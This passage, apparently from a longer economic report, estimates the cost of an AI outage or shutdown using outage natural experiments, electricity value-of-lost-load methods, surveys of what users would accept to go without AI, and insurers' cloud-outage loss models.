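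A third kind of program repays part of a borrower's debt in exchange for discounted collateral when the loan becomes too risky. During outages, this activity fell to between about a quarter and a half of its usual rate in most of Wu's comparisons. Wu does not explain the drop, which is harder to interpret because these opportunities come in bursts when prices move and because the drop did not clearly begin and end with the outages.

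The link between the AI outages and the fall in new programs is fairly convincing, even though the blockchain doesn't show who uses which AI tool. Something else, such as trouble at a cloud company, might have caused both, but the fall remained after Wu allowed for cloud disruptions on the same day. The same operators also kept releasing other software, most of it unrelated to trading, at close to the normal rate.

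These figures also give a rare estimate of C, the work that people catch up on later. Over the first three days, releases fell short by 0.33 + 0.18 + 0.34 = 0.85 of a normal day. On the fourth day, operators made up 0.23, or about 27% of the shortfall, though this rebound might be due to chance. The net loss was about 0.6 of a day's releases, or 15% of four days' normal output, with an interval from almost nothing to 31%. In Chile's blackout, people recovered nearly half of the lost activity over four days. Some of the delayed programs may have appeared after the fourth day, or operators may have given up on them because the trading opportunity had passed.

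Releases fell by a third, which is surprising because rival providers were usually still running. Hua's developers moved to another model with little visible loss, but they could keep the same tool and account, whereas a trader whose provider was down had to set up another company's tool. Many people probably don't switch when they expect the service back in a few hours, because waiting is less trouble. The cost of losing one provider could therefore be high on the first day and much lower a week later. In the first section's imaginary city, s was 0.05 for a one-day loss of one provider. Wu's figures suggest that this is too low for new software, at least before anyone makes up the delayed work.

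### Skills that remain and work that waits

People may also keep some of what an AI tool has taught them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained the most.

When the assistant failed, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The effect was stronger among agents who had used it longer and among those who had followed its suggestions more closely. The agents had apparently learned better ways to handle customers.

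A simple estimate of a shutdown's cost assumes that losing AI would undo the whole productivity gain. If AI raised output from 100 to 115, losing it would bring output back to 100, a fall of 13%. Evidence from outages suggests that output would fall by less than this, at least at first.

The support agents were well placed to learn, though, because they read each suggestion, ignored most of them and remained responsible for every reply. When software answers customers on its own, nobody gets that practice, so the study provides little evidence about how a company that has replaced most of its support staff would cope with losing AI.

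A diary study of people who delegate more to AI was less reassuring. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. The participants recorded each time they wanted to use a chatbot and how they managed without one.

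Some participants postponed tasks until the study was over. One gave up on organising information, another stopped polishing emails in English, and the teacher adjusted her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took so long. Several were reluctant to ask other people for help because they worried about being a burden. But participants also said they understood their work better and felt that it was more their own.

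Oh and colleagues did not try to measure how much output fell, and they could not have done so with ten volunteers and no comparison group. Their study is more useful for identifying losses that a count of finished tasks would miss, such as overtime and lower quality.

Voluntary trials will also tend to miss the people who would lose most without AI, or include them only in a week when they need it less. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

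### Which shutdowns these results can price

The results are useful only for shutdowns that resemble the original events. The table gives a rough s for each case.

| Shutdown | Evidence | Rough s |
|---|---|---|
| One model for a few weeks; similar models allowed | Hua | 0.03, probably below 0.09 |
| One provider for eight hours; rivals allowed | Wu | At least 0.33 for new trading programs that day; about 0 for two of three kinds already running |
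| One chatbot for four weeks; few rival chatbots | Bonabi and colleagues | 0.06 across all programmers; higher among users |
| All hosted models for a month or more | None | Unknown |

The last row matters most for a large emergency shutdown. The closest case so far is the September 3 outages, when three major services were down together for at most 93 minutes. For now, the best substitute is the s of about 0.26 from the survey of time savings, which assumes that people can still do the work unaided. Using Hua's estimate instead would reduce the estimated cost of a complete shutdown to about one-ninth, because it would assume that a nearly identical model was still running.

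The longest loss of access in these studies lasted four weeks, in 2023, so the studies can't show whether daily losses would grow or shrink over several months. Trading programs, for example, can run for a day without new code, but they become less competitive if nobody updates them.

Most of the evidence also concerns programmers, who are unusually easy to study because they leave public records. They are probably better than most workers at finding another tool. None of the events removed the older machine learning inside services such as payment filters, where a failure could do far more damage than a delay in writing code.

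A deeper problem is that the method removes anything that affects both groups. Suppose a national shutdown cuts output by 20% at firms that use AI and by 5% at firms that don't, because their suppliers are in trouble. Subtracting one from the other gives an estimate of 15%, which leaves out the 5% even though it is a real loss and belongs in K, the knock-on losses. The larger K is, the more the method misses, and in a worldwide shutdown there would be no unaffected group.

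The comparison can also overstate the loss. If Italian programmers lose six projects and their customers give all six to French programmers, the comparison shows a difference of 12 projects, even though the two countries together have lost none. An estimate for one group of workers needs correcting for such errors before it is applied to a whole economy.

### What would fill the gap

The most informative natural experiment would be one in which a region lost every hosted model for at least a month while a similar region kept them. A national order against all chatbots might create these conditions if people couldn't easily get around it. Researchers could then compare card payments and tax records, as Gonzales and colleagues did for Chile's blackout. Those records also cover firms that don't use AI, so they would include knock-on losses within the region. To see who lost most, researchers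 would also need to know how heavily each firm had used AI beforehand. Statistical agencies would have to collect that data now, because firms wouldn't reliably remember it after a shutdown.

Instead of waiting for such an event, one or more large companies could randomly choose teams to work without any AI for a month or two. Random selection would prevent teams from volunteering for an easy week. The company would record output, errors, overtime and unfinished work, and keep recording for several weeks after the tools came back to see how much the teams caught up. Giving only half of the teams advance notice would show how much a warning helps.

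The number of teams depends on how small a loss the company wants to detect. A common rule of thumb is:

**Teams needed in each group ≈ 16 × (normal spread in output between teams ÷ smallest loss to detect)²**

If the standard deviation of output across teams is 20% of the average, a trial with 16 teams without AI and 16 with it would detect a 20% loss of output about four times in five. Detecting a 5% loss equally often would take 256 teams in each group. A fairly small trial could therefore test whether losing all AI reduces output by as much as the survey of time savings implies, but measuring a small loss precisely would take a much larger one.

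Some people would cheat. In a study that lasted only four days, Oh and colleagues excluded one of eleven participants for not following the rules. The company would need to block AI on its devices, including features built into search and office software, and record how much people still used it. Analysts could then scale up the result to account for the remaining use, as Hua did for developers who used Fable 5 only part of the time.

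A team that loses AI can still get help from teams that have it, which it couldn't do in a real shutdown. The company could test for this by removing AI from one team in ten at some offices and from every team at others. If affected teams lose 10% of their output when few teams lose AI and 25% when all do, then help from colleagues offset more than half of the loss in the first group. Hospitals and emergency services could not safely run such a trial on live work, so evidence about them would have to come from drills.

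## Value of lost load and what people would accept to go without AI

Electricity planners have to price blackouts before they happen, because they need to know how much to spend on preventing them. Their usual measure is the *value of lost load*:

**Value of lost load = customers' total loss ÷ electricity not delivered**

Planners express the value of lost load in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh). An average Texas home uses one MWh in a little over three weeks. If a blackout leaves 2 MWh undelivered and costs customers $20,000, the value of lost load is $10,000 per MWh. A power line that prevents 50 MWh of blackouts a year is then worth up to $500,000 a year. Stix and colleagues use such values to price blackouts that AI might cause, but dividing the total cost by the amount of service lost could also put a price on losing AI.

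### Four ways to estimate it

The most direct method is a survey that asks customers what an outage would cost them, or what they would pay to avoid it. A survey can cover outages of any length, including ones that have never happened. But people may misjudge their losses or overstate what they would pay.

Researchers can also estimate the value of lost load from what people spend on backup. A shop that pays $600 a year for a generator, and expects it to supply 0.05 MWh a year during outages, values that electricity at $12,000 per MWh at least. This method uses real spending, but researchers learn little from it about people who can't afford a generator or who live where blackouts are rare. The closest equivalent for AI would be a firm's spending on a second provider, although many firms pay two providers for other reasons.

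Dividing economic output by electricity use is a cheap way to estimate the value of lost load because it needs only published statistics. If a city produces $50 million of value added a day and uses 5,000 MWh, the estimate is $10,000 per MWh. This assumes that production stops completely without electricity and that firms don't make up the lost output later. It also leaves out damage such as spoiled food. The method would be even less accurate for AI, because it would attribute to AI everything that AI-using firms produce, including what they could produce without it.

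Case studies measure the loss after a real outage, as Gonzales and colleagues did for Chile. These studies give the most realistic figures, but only for the kinds of outage that have already happened.

Estimates of the value of lost load vary widely by method, customer and place. The Alaska Center for Energy and Power's research review, *Value of Lost Load (VOLL)*, concludes that no universal value exists and recommends using a range.

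### The Texas study

A survey in Texas shows how much the value of lost load depends on who loses power and for how long. The consultancy Brattle carried it out for ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, and the results appear in ERCOT's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024). Brattle and its partners emailed 88,667 households and 148,729 businesses in spring 2024, but only 3.4% of the households and 1.2% of the businesses completed the survey.

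Each respondent considered eight hypothetical outages, which differed in season, length and whether the customer was warned. Brattle offered households a service that would keep their power on during the outage for a one-off fee. It then offered a higher fee to households that accepted a low one, and a lower fee to those that refused a high one. Businesses listed items such as lost revenue, spoiled materials and labour, then estimated their costs directly. Brattle reweighted the answers to match the state's population and mix of industries.

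The table gives the results in dollars per MWh for an outage on a weekday afternoon without warning.

| Length | All customers | Medium and large businesses | Small businesses | Households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $35,685 | $22,721 | $666,907 | $3,964 |
| 4 hours | $13,340 | $8,064 | $253,454 | $2,039 |
| 8 hours | $10,435 | $6,507 | $195,591 | $1,407 |
| 16 hours | $13,581 | $9,463 | $239,280 | $1,091 |

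The loss per MWh is so high for small businesses mostly because it is divided by a small amount of electricity. An average small business uses about as much electricity as a home, just under 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in an hour, but it loses $1,268 in a one-hour outage, while a household would pay only about $7 to avoid one. Medium and large businesses lose $7,413 on average, but they use about 170 times as much electricity as small ones, so their loss per MWh is much lower.

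Small businesses use 3% of the electricity but account for more than half of the overall $35,685. An AI estimate could be equally lopsided if a few customers used very little AI but had large losses.

Longer outages cost more in total but usually less per MWh, because much of the damage happens at the start. A medium or large business loses $7,413 in the first hour and only $929 more in the second. Between eight and sixteen hours, however, its loss almost triples while the undelivered electricity only doubles, so the loss per MWh rises again. This rise could be chance, since the 95% intervals for all customers overlap ($8,895 to $12,630 at eight hours and $10,597 to $18,716 at sixteen), or it could reflect physical damage. When the Alaska Center for Energy and Power surveyed three businesses, their losses per MWh fell as outages got longer, except where infrastructure damage raised them.

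Texans paid roughly $100 per MWh for electricity in 2024, averaged over all customers, so the loss from a one-hour outage was about 350 times the price of the lost electricity. A household that would pay $7 to avoid the outage would have spent less than 30 cents on that electricity. The gap exists because people keep buying electricity until one more unit is barely worth its price, whereas a blackout also takes away the most valuable units, such as those that run the refrigerator and the cash register, and leaves staff idle. AI providers' revenue will understate the cost of a shutdown for the same reason, though there is no reason to expect the same ratio.

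Advance warning of an outage helped businesses more than households. It reduced the cost of a one-hour outage by 45% for small businesses and 28% for medium and large ones, but lowered the amount a household would pay to avoid one by only $1.65. Still, 35% of medium and large businesses said that no amount of warning would help.

The overall value also depends on who is exempt. Grid operators rarely cut off very large customers connected directly to high-voltage lines. Excluding them raises the one-hour value to $61,394, because they use a lot of electricity but lose relatively little per MWh. Exempting some users from an AI shutdown could likewise raise the average loss per unit while lowering the total.

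These results are less certain than they look. The 95% interval for the one-hour value runs from $24,721 to $53,384, and it does not account for the possibility that the businesses with the most to lose were the most likely to reply. Reweighting can correct for too few restaurants in the sample, but it can't correct the bias if the restaurants that replied are unusually worried about blackouts.

The survey also misses much of the harm to other people. Public safety customers such as hospitals and fire stations put their average loss at $3,680, less than half of what manufacturers reported. Brattle asked them for their own costs, which would not include harm to patients. A similar survey about AI would leave out much of K, the knock-on losses.

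### Choosing a unit for AI

Applying the method to AI requires something to put in place of the megawatt-hour. There are four obvious candidates:

| Unit | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Providers already count tokens | An agent can spend millions on a trivial job, while a short answer can be worth a lot |
| User-day | Easy to count, and fits surveys of what people would accept | Treats light and heavy users alike |
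| Assisted hour | Easy to relate to wages and value added | Misses AI that runs without a person, and relies on workers' memory |
| Completed task | Closest to what customers want | Tasks have no standard size |

The assisted hour, an hour in which someone works with AI, is probably the best unit for office work, because surveys already measure it. Completed tasks are a better unit for automatic systems such as fraud filters, because nobody works alongside them. A bank could, for example, report its loss per thousand payments left unchecked. A full estimate would need both units and would have to avoid counting the same work twice.

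Dividing the loss identity from the first section by the number of assisted hours lost gives:

**Value of a lost assisted hour = v × s + k − c**

Here v is the value added in an assisted hour, s is the share that no fallback replaces, k is the knock-on loss per hour and c is the value of the work people catch up on later. Suppose a worker produces $80 in an assisted hour. If s is 0.26, as in the survey of time savings, losing AI for that hour costs about $21 before accounting for k and c. A $20 monthly subscription used for 20 hours a month costs only $1 an hour.

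The next table applies the formula to an imaginary region that loses all its AI for either one day or a month of 20 working days. The region normally has 10,000 assisted hours a day, and all the inputs are invented.

| Customers | Share of hours | Loss per hour, one day | Loss per hour, one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancies | 60% | 100 × 0.30 + 2 − 20 = $12 | 100 × 0.25 + 5 − 2 = $28 |
| Call centres | 30% | 50 × 0.40 + 10 − 2 = $28 | 50 × 0.30 + 8 − 0 = $23 |
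| Small online shops | 10% | 60 × 0.50 + 15 − 5 = $40 | 60 × 0.40 + 20 − 1 = $43 |
| All customers | 100% | $19.60 | $28.00 |

After a day without AI, the consultants can catch up by working late. They can't make up a whole month that way, so their loss per hour more than doubles. Call centres can't go back and answer the calls they missed, but within a month they can hire temporary staff, so their loss per hour falls.

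The total is $196,000 for the day and $5.6 million for the month. Multiplying the one-day value by a month's hours would give $3.9 million, 30% too low. In Texas, the loss per unit fell as outages grew from one hour to eight. With AI, the loss per unit could rise with outage length if most short interruptions cost little because the work can wait. An estimate therefore needs a separate value for each outage length.

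An assisted hour may also be worth less to the employer than the time savings imply. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed Korean workers and found that generative AI reduced working time by 3.8%. But the time workers saved was almost uncorrelated with changes in their output, because they took most of it as leisure on the job. If that is typical, a shutdown would reduce output by less than an s of 0.26 suggests. Workers would still be worse off, because they would lose that leisure.

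### Where the comparison with electricity fails

Much AI work can wait until an outage ends, unlike refrigeration. The formula accounts for this through c, but c is hard to measure with surveys, and ERCOT lists production that firms make up later among the effects that may be hard to capture. It would be better to survey firms a week or two after an AI outage, when they know how much they caught up.

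Hours of AI use also vary in quality much more than kWh do, and an hour with a small model can be worth far less than an hour with the best one. Suppose a shutdown removes only the strongest models, and everyone moves to weaker ones and produces 10% less. No assisted hours are lost, so dividing the loss by the service not delivered would mean dividing by zero. Counting every hour that the shutdown affects, and including the drop in quality in s, avoids this problem.

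Counting affected hours also matters because users can switch from one model to another. Suppose a provider fails during 100 assisted hours, users move 90 of them to a rival, and the total loss is $500. The loss is $5 per affected hour, or $50 for each of the 10 undelivered hours. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who multiplied the $50 by all the affected hours in a similar outage would overstate the loss tenfold.

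People also have less experience of losing AI than of losing power. Most have lived through a power cut, yet ERCOT warns against using its estimates for one-day and three-day outages directly in planning for long emergencies. It cites research suggesting that people's answers about long outages are less informed by experience. No large group has lost every AI model for a month, so people answering a survey about it would be guessing.

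### What households would accept

Private use of AI has no output to measure, so economists ask people how much money they would accept to go without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each user one randomly chosen sum, between $1 and $500, to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The share of people who refused each sum forms a demand curve. The median valuation is the sum that half of users would accept, and the mean valuation is the area under the curve up to $500.

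The mean rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median rose from $3.40 to $11.40. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median was only 52 cents. The yearly total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve months:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18 to 64 | 205.8 million | 206.3 million |
| Share using generative AI | 48% | 56% |
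| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Mean per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

About $31 billion of the $56 billion increase came from higher valuations and $19 billion from new users. The remaining $5 billion or so came from the two together, because the new users also had the higher valuations. The calculation leaves out everyone over 64.

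The $183 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported for July 2026 was 58% more than a year earlier. The average valuation per user fell slightly between March and July, so all of the growth over those months came from new users. If the average was no higher than $124.50 a month, the United States must have had at least 122 million users by July.

These sums are far larger than what consumers pay. The March paper compares the $172 billion with about $14 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. In earlier slides, Collis, one of its co-authors, compared $97 billion of consumer benefit in 2024 with about $7 billion of US revenue. The $97 billion is probably too high, because it uses the $98 mean from July 2025, and valuations seem to have been much lower in 2024.

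The March mean is about $4 per user per day, whereas Texas households would pay about $31 to avoid a day without electricity. The AI figure is the amount people would accept to go without it, not what they would pay to keep it. People usually name a higher sum when they are giving up something they already have, so the true gap is probably wider. Most people still depend much less on AI than on electricity, at least at home.

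### How far to trust the mean

The mean is eleven times the median and depends heavily on the $500 limit. The curve that Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted can be reconstructed from the published mean and median. On that curve, about 29% of users would need more than $100 to go without AI, and they account for roughly nine tenths of the total. With a $200 limit, the mean would be about $65 and the yearly total about $90 billion. With a $1,000 limit, the mean would be about $200 and the yearly total about $280 billion. The mean would keep growing as the limit rose.

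Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the limit conservative because 12% of people refused even $500. But the reconstructed curve implies that about 17% would refuse $500, so it may overstate how many people have very high valuations. The total is best treated as a rough guide to scale, between several tens of billions and a few hundred billion dollars a year.

Which average to use depends on the question. A government that wanted to compensate every user in full would need the mean. An official who wanted to know how many people would strongly object to a shutdown would learn more from the median, since half of users would accept the price of a lunch to go without AI for a month.

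The time AI saves at home offers a rough check on the sums people would accept to go without it. Blank and his co-authors studied the browsing of more than 200,000 American households up to 2024. They estimated that generative AI makes people 76% to 176% more efficient at digital chores such as travel planning and job hunting, according to Stanford (2026). An hour of chores with AI would therefore take 1.76 to 2.76 hours without it. If people value their free time at $15 an hour, the time saved is worth $11 to $26 for each hour of chores done with AI. To match the mean sum, a user would need to spend five to eleven hours a month on such chores, and to match the median, no more than an hour, both of which are plausible for different people.

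### Hypothetical answers and real money

Nobody in the AI surveys received money or gave anything up, and people often answer differently when the choice is real. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* cites Foster and Burrows's review of 77 studies, in which the median amount people said they would pay was up to 39% higher than in real trials. Correcting for an exaggeration of that size would reduce the $172 billion to about $124 billion. However, the review covers what people would pay, and the error in what they would accept to go without AI could be different.

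The method has some support from real payments. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, 2018) compared survey answers with choices by people who actually had to give up Facebook in return for money, and reported consistent results. This is weak evidence of the exact amount people would accept to give up AI, which they use for other purposes. However, if people exaggerate by the same proportion in each survey, the growth between surveys is more reliable than the totals.

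Auctions could provide a stronger test. *How much is social media worth?* describes auctions in which people named the payment they would need to stop using Facebook. In a simple version, the person who asks for the least gives up the service and is paid the second-lowest amount requested. Asking for more than they need doesn't raise the winner's payment and risks losing a worthwhile deal, so people do best by naming the lowest payment they would accept.

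Checking that people gave up AI would be harder than checking that they gave up Facebook. Researchers can ask for screenshots that show how long someone spent in an app, but many people use several AI products and encounter others built into ordinary software.

### Losing AI alone or together

Survey respondents state how much compensation they would need to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. In a shutdown, everyone would lose it at once, which could be much better or much worse for each person than losing it alone.

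Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, found that American college students who used TikTok would pay $55 on average for four weeks of access. Yet the same students would pay $24 on average to have it switched off for everyone on their campus, themselves included. Adding up what each student would pay for access would suggest that switching TikTok off harmed them, even though they would, on average, have paid to have it switched off. Students who used an app they wished didn't exist most often said they did so for fear of missing out.

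Some uses of AI are similarly competitive. If 100 people apply for ten jobs and all use a chatbot to polish their applications, an applicant who alone loses access may miss out on a job, but ten people still get jobs if everyone loses access. Adding up the 100 individual losses would therefore count a disadvantage that nobody suffers in a general shutdown.

Parents seem to feel pressure to buy their teenagers AI for school when other teenagers use it. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager, and some of them received one. Parents would pay $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of other teenagers using AI, so a rise from 20% to 80% added about $11, or more than 60%.

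Many of the same parents would have preferred that no students could use AI. This was true of 44% of parents who had read only about its benefits, and 57% of those who had also read about a trial in which students who had used AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. Reading about the trial had almost no effect on what parents would pay for their own child to use AI. These results cover only education, and someone who uses AI to understand a medical letter gains nothing when other people lose access to it.

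Fallbacks can also improve when everybody needs them. In January 2025, when TikTok faced a ban in the United States, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) asked 900 young users how much they would need to be paid to give up another app. More of them valued Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat more highly under a nationwide ban than if only they lost TikTok, partly because they expected their friends and favourite creators to move there too. After an AI shutdown, programmers might similarly return to answering each other's questions on public forums, which would make the forums more useful.

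Other fallbacks would get worse in a general shutdown. A person who loses AI alone can ask a friend to run a question through a chatbot, or hire a tutor or translator who is free next week. If everyone lost AI, the friend would have no chatbot either, and more people would be competing for the same tutors and translators. Companies that rely on AI for customer service would also respond more slowly, even to people who never use a chatbot.

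The individual sums could therefore be too high for competitive uses and too low for practical ones. A new survey could separate the two kinds of use by offering half of its respondents money to give up AI while everyone else keeps it, and asking the other half how much compensation they would need if the whole country lost it. Asking both groups what they use AI for would show for which uses the answers differ.

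## Pricing an outage the way insurers do

Insurers calculate the cost of an outage from firms' accounts instead of asking people to imagine it. They also need to know how many customers could claim at once, because one cloud or software failure can hit thousands of firms on the same day. So they make up a scenario and work out what each affected firm would lose. The *economic loss* is everything the event would cost society, and the *insured loss* is the part insurers would pay. The economic loss matters more to an official considering a shutdown, because insurance moves a loss from one firm to another without reducing it.

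### From a failed provider to a claim

Georgiou (2024), in *Triple threat*, a white paper from the insurers Beazley and Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re, publishes the formulas and assumptions behind three imaginary malware attacks. The analyst chooses what fails and estimates the *footprint*, the share of firms affected. Each of those firms then has a loss from business interruption:

**Interruption loss = daily revenue × share of revenue lost × gross margin × days of outage**

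Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a firm sells. The formula includes it because a shop that loses sales also has less stock to replace. The white paper uses margins from 20% in food and agriculture to 66% in software, and 100% for banks.

Insurers don't pay all of this. Cyber policies usually have a *waiting period*, the first hours of an outage, during which the firm bears its own losses. A broker quoted in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Insuring the Cloud* puts it at eight to 24 hours or more. Policies also cap the total payment, often with a lower cap for business interruption. Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide's *Cloud Down* (2018) sets the lower cap at 56% of the total cap for policies of $1 million or more.

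Because policies have waiting periods and limits, using the average outage length can give the wrong payment. Suppose half of the affected firms recover after six hours and half after 18. With a 12-hour waiting period, the slower half can each claim for six hours, but a calculation based on the 12-hour average would show no payment. Georgiou therefore uses a distribution of outage lengths in which one outage in ten lasts at least twice the average, and calculates the payment at 21 points along it.

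When an AI provider fails, its customers can lose business even though their own computers still work. Insurers call this *contingent business interruption* because the fault lies with a supplier. The white paper assumes, based on expert judgement rather than measurement, that a firm whose supplier is hit loses half as much as a firm that is hit directly.

### A portfolio that depends on one AI provider

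This hypothetical example has 5,505 business-services firms that all use the same AI provider. The number of firms, their revenues and the share with insurance are invented. The margin and policy limits come from the white paper. So do the shares of revenue lost, which are halved because the failure is at a supplier. The 56% rule from *Cloud Down* applies to the medium and large firms.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
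|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 5,000 | 500 | 5 |
| Daily revenue per firm | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Share of revenue lost | 45% | 41.5% | 34% |
| Gross margin | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Daily loss per firm | $1,440 | $13,280 | $1,088,000 |
| Firms with insurance | 500 | 100 | 2 |
| Most an insurer pays per firm | $800,000 | $952,000 | $15.1 million |

Together the firms lose $19.3 million a day, of which the insured firms lose $4.2 million. With a 12-hour waiting period, the totals are:

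| Length of outage | Economic loss | Insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $4.8 million | 0 | 0% |
| 1 day | $19.3 million | $2.1 million | 11% |
| 3 days | $57.8 million | $10.6 million | 18% |
| 30 days | $578 million | $91 million | 16% |
| 90 days | $1,735 million | $190 million | 11% |

The insured share rises at first because the waiting period takes up less of a longer outage. It later falls because the two large insured firms reach their limits after about two weeks, and the medium ones reach theirs before the 90 days end. Insured losses are therefore an especially poor guide to economic losses for very short and very long outages, and multiplying them by a constant won't fix that.

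The economic column is also incomplete because it includes only lost gross margin. The translation agency from the first section adds $700 of value a day. If it pays $400 of that to its translators and treats their pay as a direct cost, its gross margin is $300, but an idle day still costs society $700.

The formula can also overstate the loss to society, because it ignores sales that competitors gain or that the firm itself makes later.

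### Which assumptions move the answer

Georgiou tested the malware model by increasing several assumptions 50%, one at a time. A 50% larger footprint raised the insured loss by 50% in every attack. Longer outages had a smaller effect, partly because limits cap payments and partly because some costs, such as investigating a failed attack, don't depend on how long systems are down.

That ranking might not hold for AI outages, because the model leaves out waiting periods. The omission matters little for attacks that stop firms working for weeks, but according to the white paper, it can matter for short outages. In the imaginary portfolio, lengthening a three-day outage by half raises the insured loss by 60%, because the waiting period stays at 12 hours. Lengthening a 30-day outage by half raises the loss by only 34%, because the large firms have already reached their limits.

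Raising everything by the same percentage also hides the fact that some assumptions are much less certain than others. In the white paper's phishing attack, the malware shuts down 1.2% of the firms with the best security and 17% of those with the worst, so misjudging firms' security could make the estimated footprint many times too large or too small.

For AI, the weakest assumption is probably the share of revenue lost. A small firm that loses 45% of its revenue when a chatbot fails must depend on it heavily. If AI assists half of a firm's work hours and s is 0.26, as the survey of time savings implies, the firm loses about 13% of its output. At the average American workplace, where AI assists 6.3% of hours, the loss is about 1.6%. Putting these shares into the portfolio changes the economic loss from a three-day outage a great deal:

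| Share of revenue lost | Economic loss, three days |
|---|---|
| 34% to 45% (the white paper's shares, halved) | $57.8 million |
| 13% (AI assists half of all hours) | $18.7 million |
| 1.6% (average workplace) | $2.3 million |

The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, and none accounts for switching to a rival provider. Firms could narrow this range by recording their revenue during outages. Georgiou points out that this share should be measurable for computer failures in general, but few people have measured it systematically.

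### Why one scenario costs $15 billion and another $3.5 trillion

*Cloud Down*, from the London insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR Worldwide, is the closest published scenario to an AI provider's failure. In the scenario, one of the top 15 American cloud providers fails completely in every region. No customers recover during the first half of the outage, and then they recover at a steady rate. The model covers 12.4 million US businesses and uses data on each one's cloud provider, with industry averages where that data is missing.

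For each business, the model multiplies daily revenue by a factor for how much of its trade happens online, and then by its gross profit ratio. It then allows for backup plans and for the time firms need to get back to normal. These are the results for the largest provider, in billions of dollars:

| Length of outage | Economic loss | Insured loss, 8-hour waiting period | Insured loss, 24-hour waiting period |
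|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day to 1 day | 5.9 | 1.08 | 0.68 |
| 3 to 6 days | 14.7 | 2.75 | 2.34 |
| 5.5 to 11 days | 23.8 | 4.23 | 3.88 |

The widely quoted $15 billion comes from the middle row and has a 95% interval of $11 billion to $19 billion. That interval covers uncertainty within the model, such as when each firm recovers, but not losses the model leaves out.

An outage about six times as long costs only 2.5 times as much, because backup plans take effect and firms return to normal slowly even after a short outage. A longer waiting period cuts the insured loss by 37% in the shortest outage but by only 8% in the longest.

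Manufacturing accounts for $8.6 billion of the $14.7 billion and finance for only $0.4 billion, because the model counts little except electronic trade and manufacturers take many orders electronically. Losses from an AI outage would probably be spread quite differently across industries, since finance is among the heaviest users of generative AI and much of the work AI helps with is not online selling.

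The scenario is also more severe than any of the 74 cloud outages from 2009 to 2015 that Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide examined. Twelve of them lasted half a day or more, and the longest lasted three and a half days. Most affected only some of a provider's regions.

Lloyd's (2023), working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, estimated that a hypothetical cyber-attack on a major payments system would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, more than 200 times the cloud figure.

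Geography explains a small part of the gap. The United States alone accounts for $1.1 trillion of the total, about 75 times the cloud loss. The rest comes from what fails, how long it fails for, and which losses the analysts count. A manufacturer whose ordering website is down can often take orders by phone, but if payments stop working, even businesses that use no cloud service may be unable to sell anything. The payments figure also measures lost GDP over five years, so it includes a slow recovery across the whole economy, whereas *Cloud Down* counts losses only until the affected firms are back to normal. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributes.

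The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by how likely each one is. The mildest costs $2.2 trillion and the worst $16 trillion. From mildest to worst, Lloyd's gives the three versions probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% over five years, or 3.94% in total. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of about $140 billion. The $3.5 trillion is what the attack would cost if it happened, so it isn't comparable to the expected loss from another risk.

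A shutdown of chatbots and coding agents would resemble the cloud scenario more than the payments scenario, since most firms could keep trading. If the shutdown also removed the machine learning that screens payments, it could start to resemble the payments scenario.

### Checking the figures against a real outage

On October 20, 2025, part of Amazon's cloud failed. The analytics company CyberCube estimated that the outage affected about 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, according to Recamara, in *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M*. CyberCube expected the true cost to be near the low end because the outage was short, Amazon would probably compensate customers, and many firms wouldn't bother to claim.

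Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and designs insurance for them, put the financial loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). If both companies' estimates are roughly right, the top of CyberCube's range would mean that insurers paid for nearly the whole loss. *Cloud Down* estimates that insurers would pay less than a fifth of the loss from an outage of up to a day. The bottom of CyberCube's range is more believable, at 6% to 8% of Parametrix's figure, although CyberCube may have counted losses outside the United States.

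Payouts depended heavily on waiting periods. Parametrix recorded a severe phase of 2 hours 36 minutes and a patchier one of 7.5 hours. If an insurer treats the phases separately, a policy with an eight-hour waiting period pays nothing, because neither phase lasts that long. If the insurer combines them, the outage lasts about ten hours, which leaves about two hours to claim for. Parametrix combined them for its own policies, which pay automatically when its monitoring detects a long enough outage. Those policies typically have waiting periods of three hours or more for this part of Amazon's cloud, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage could cost US businesses up to £560m*.

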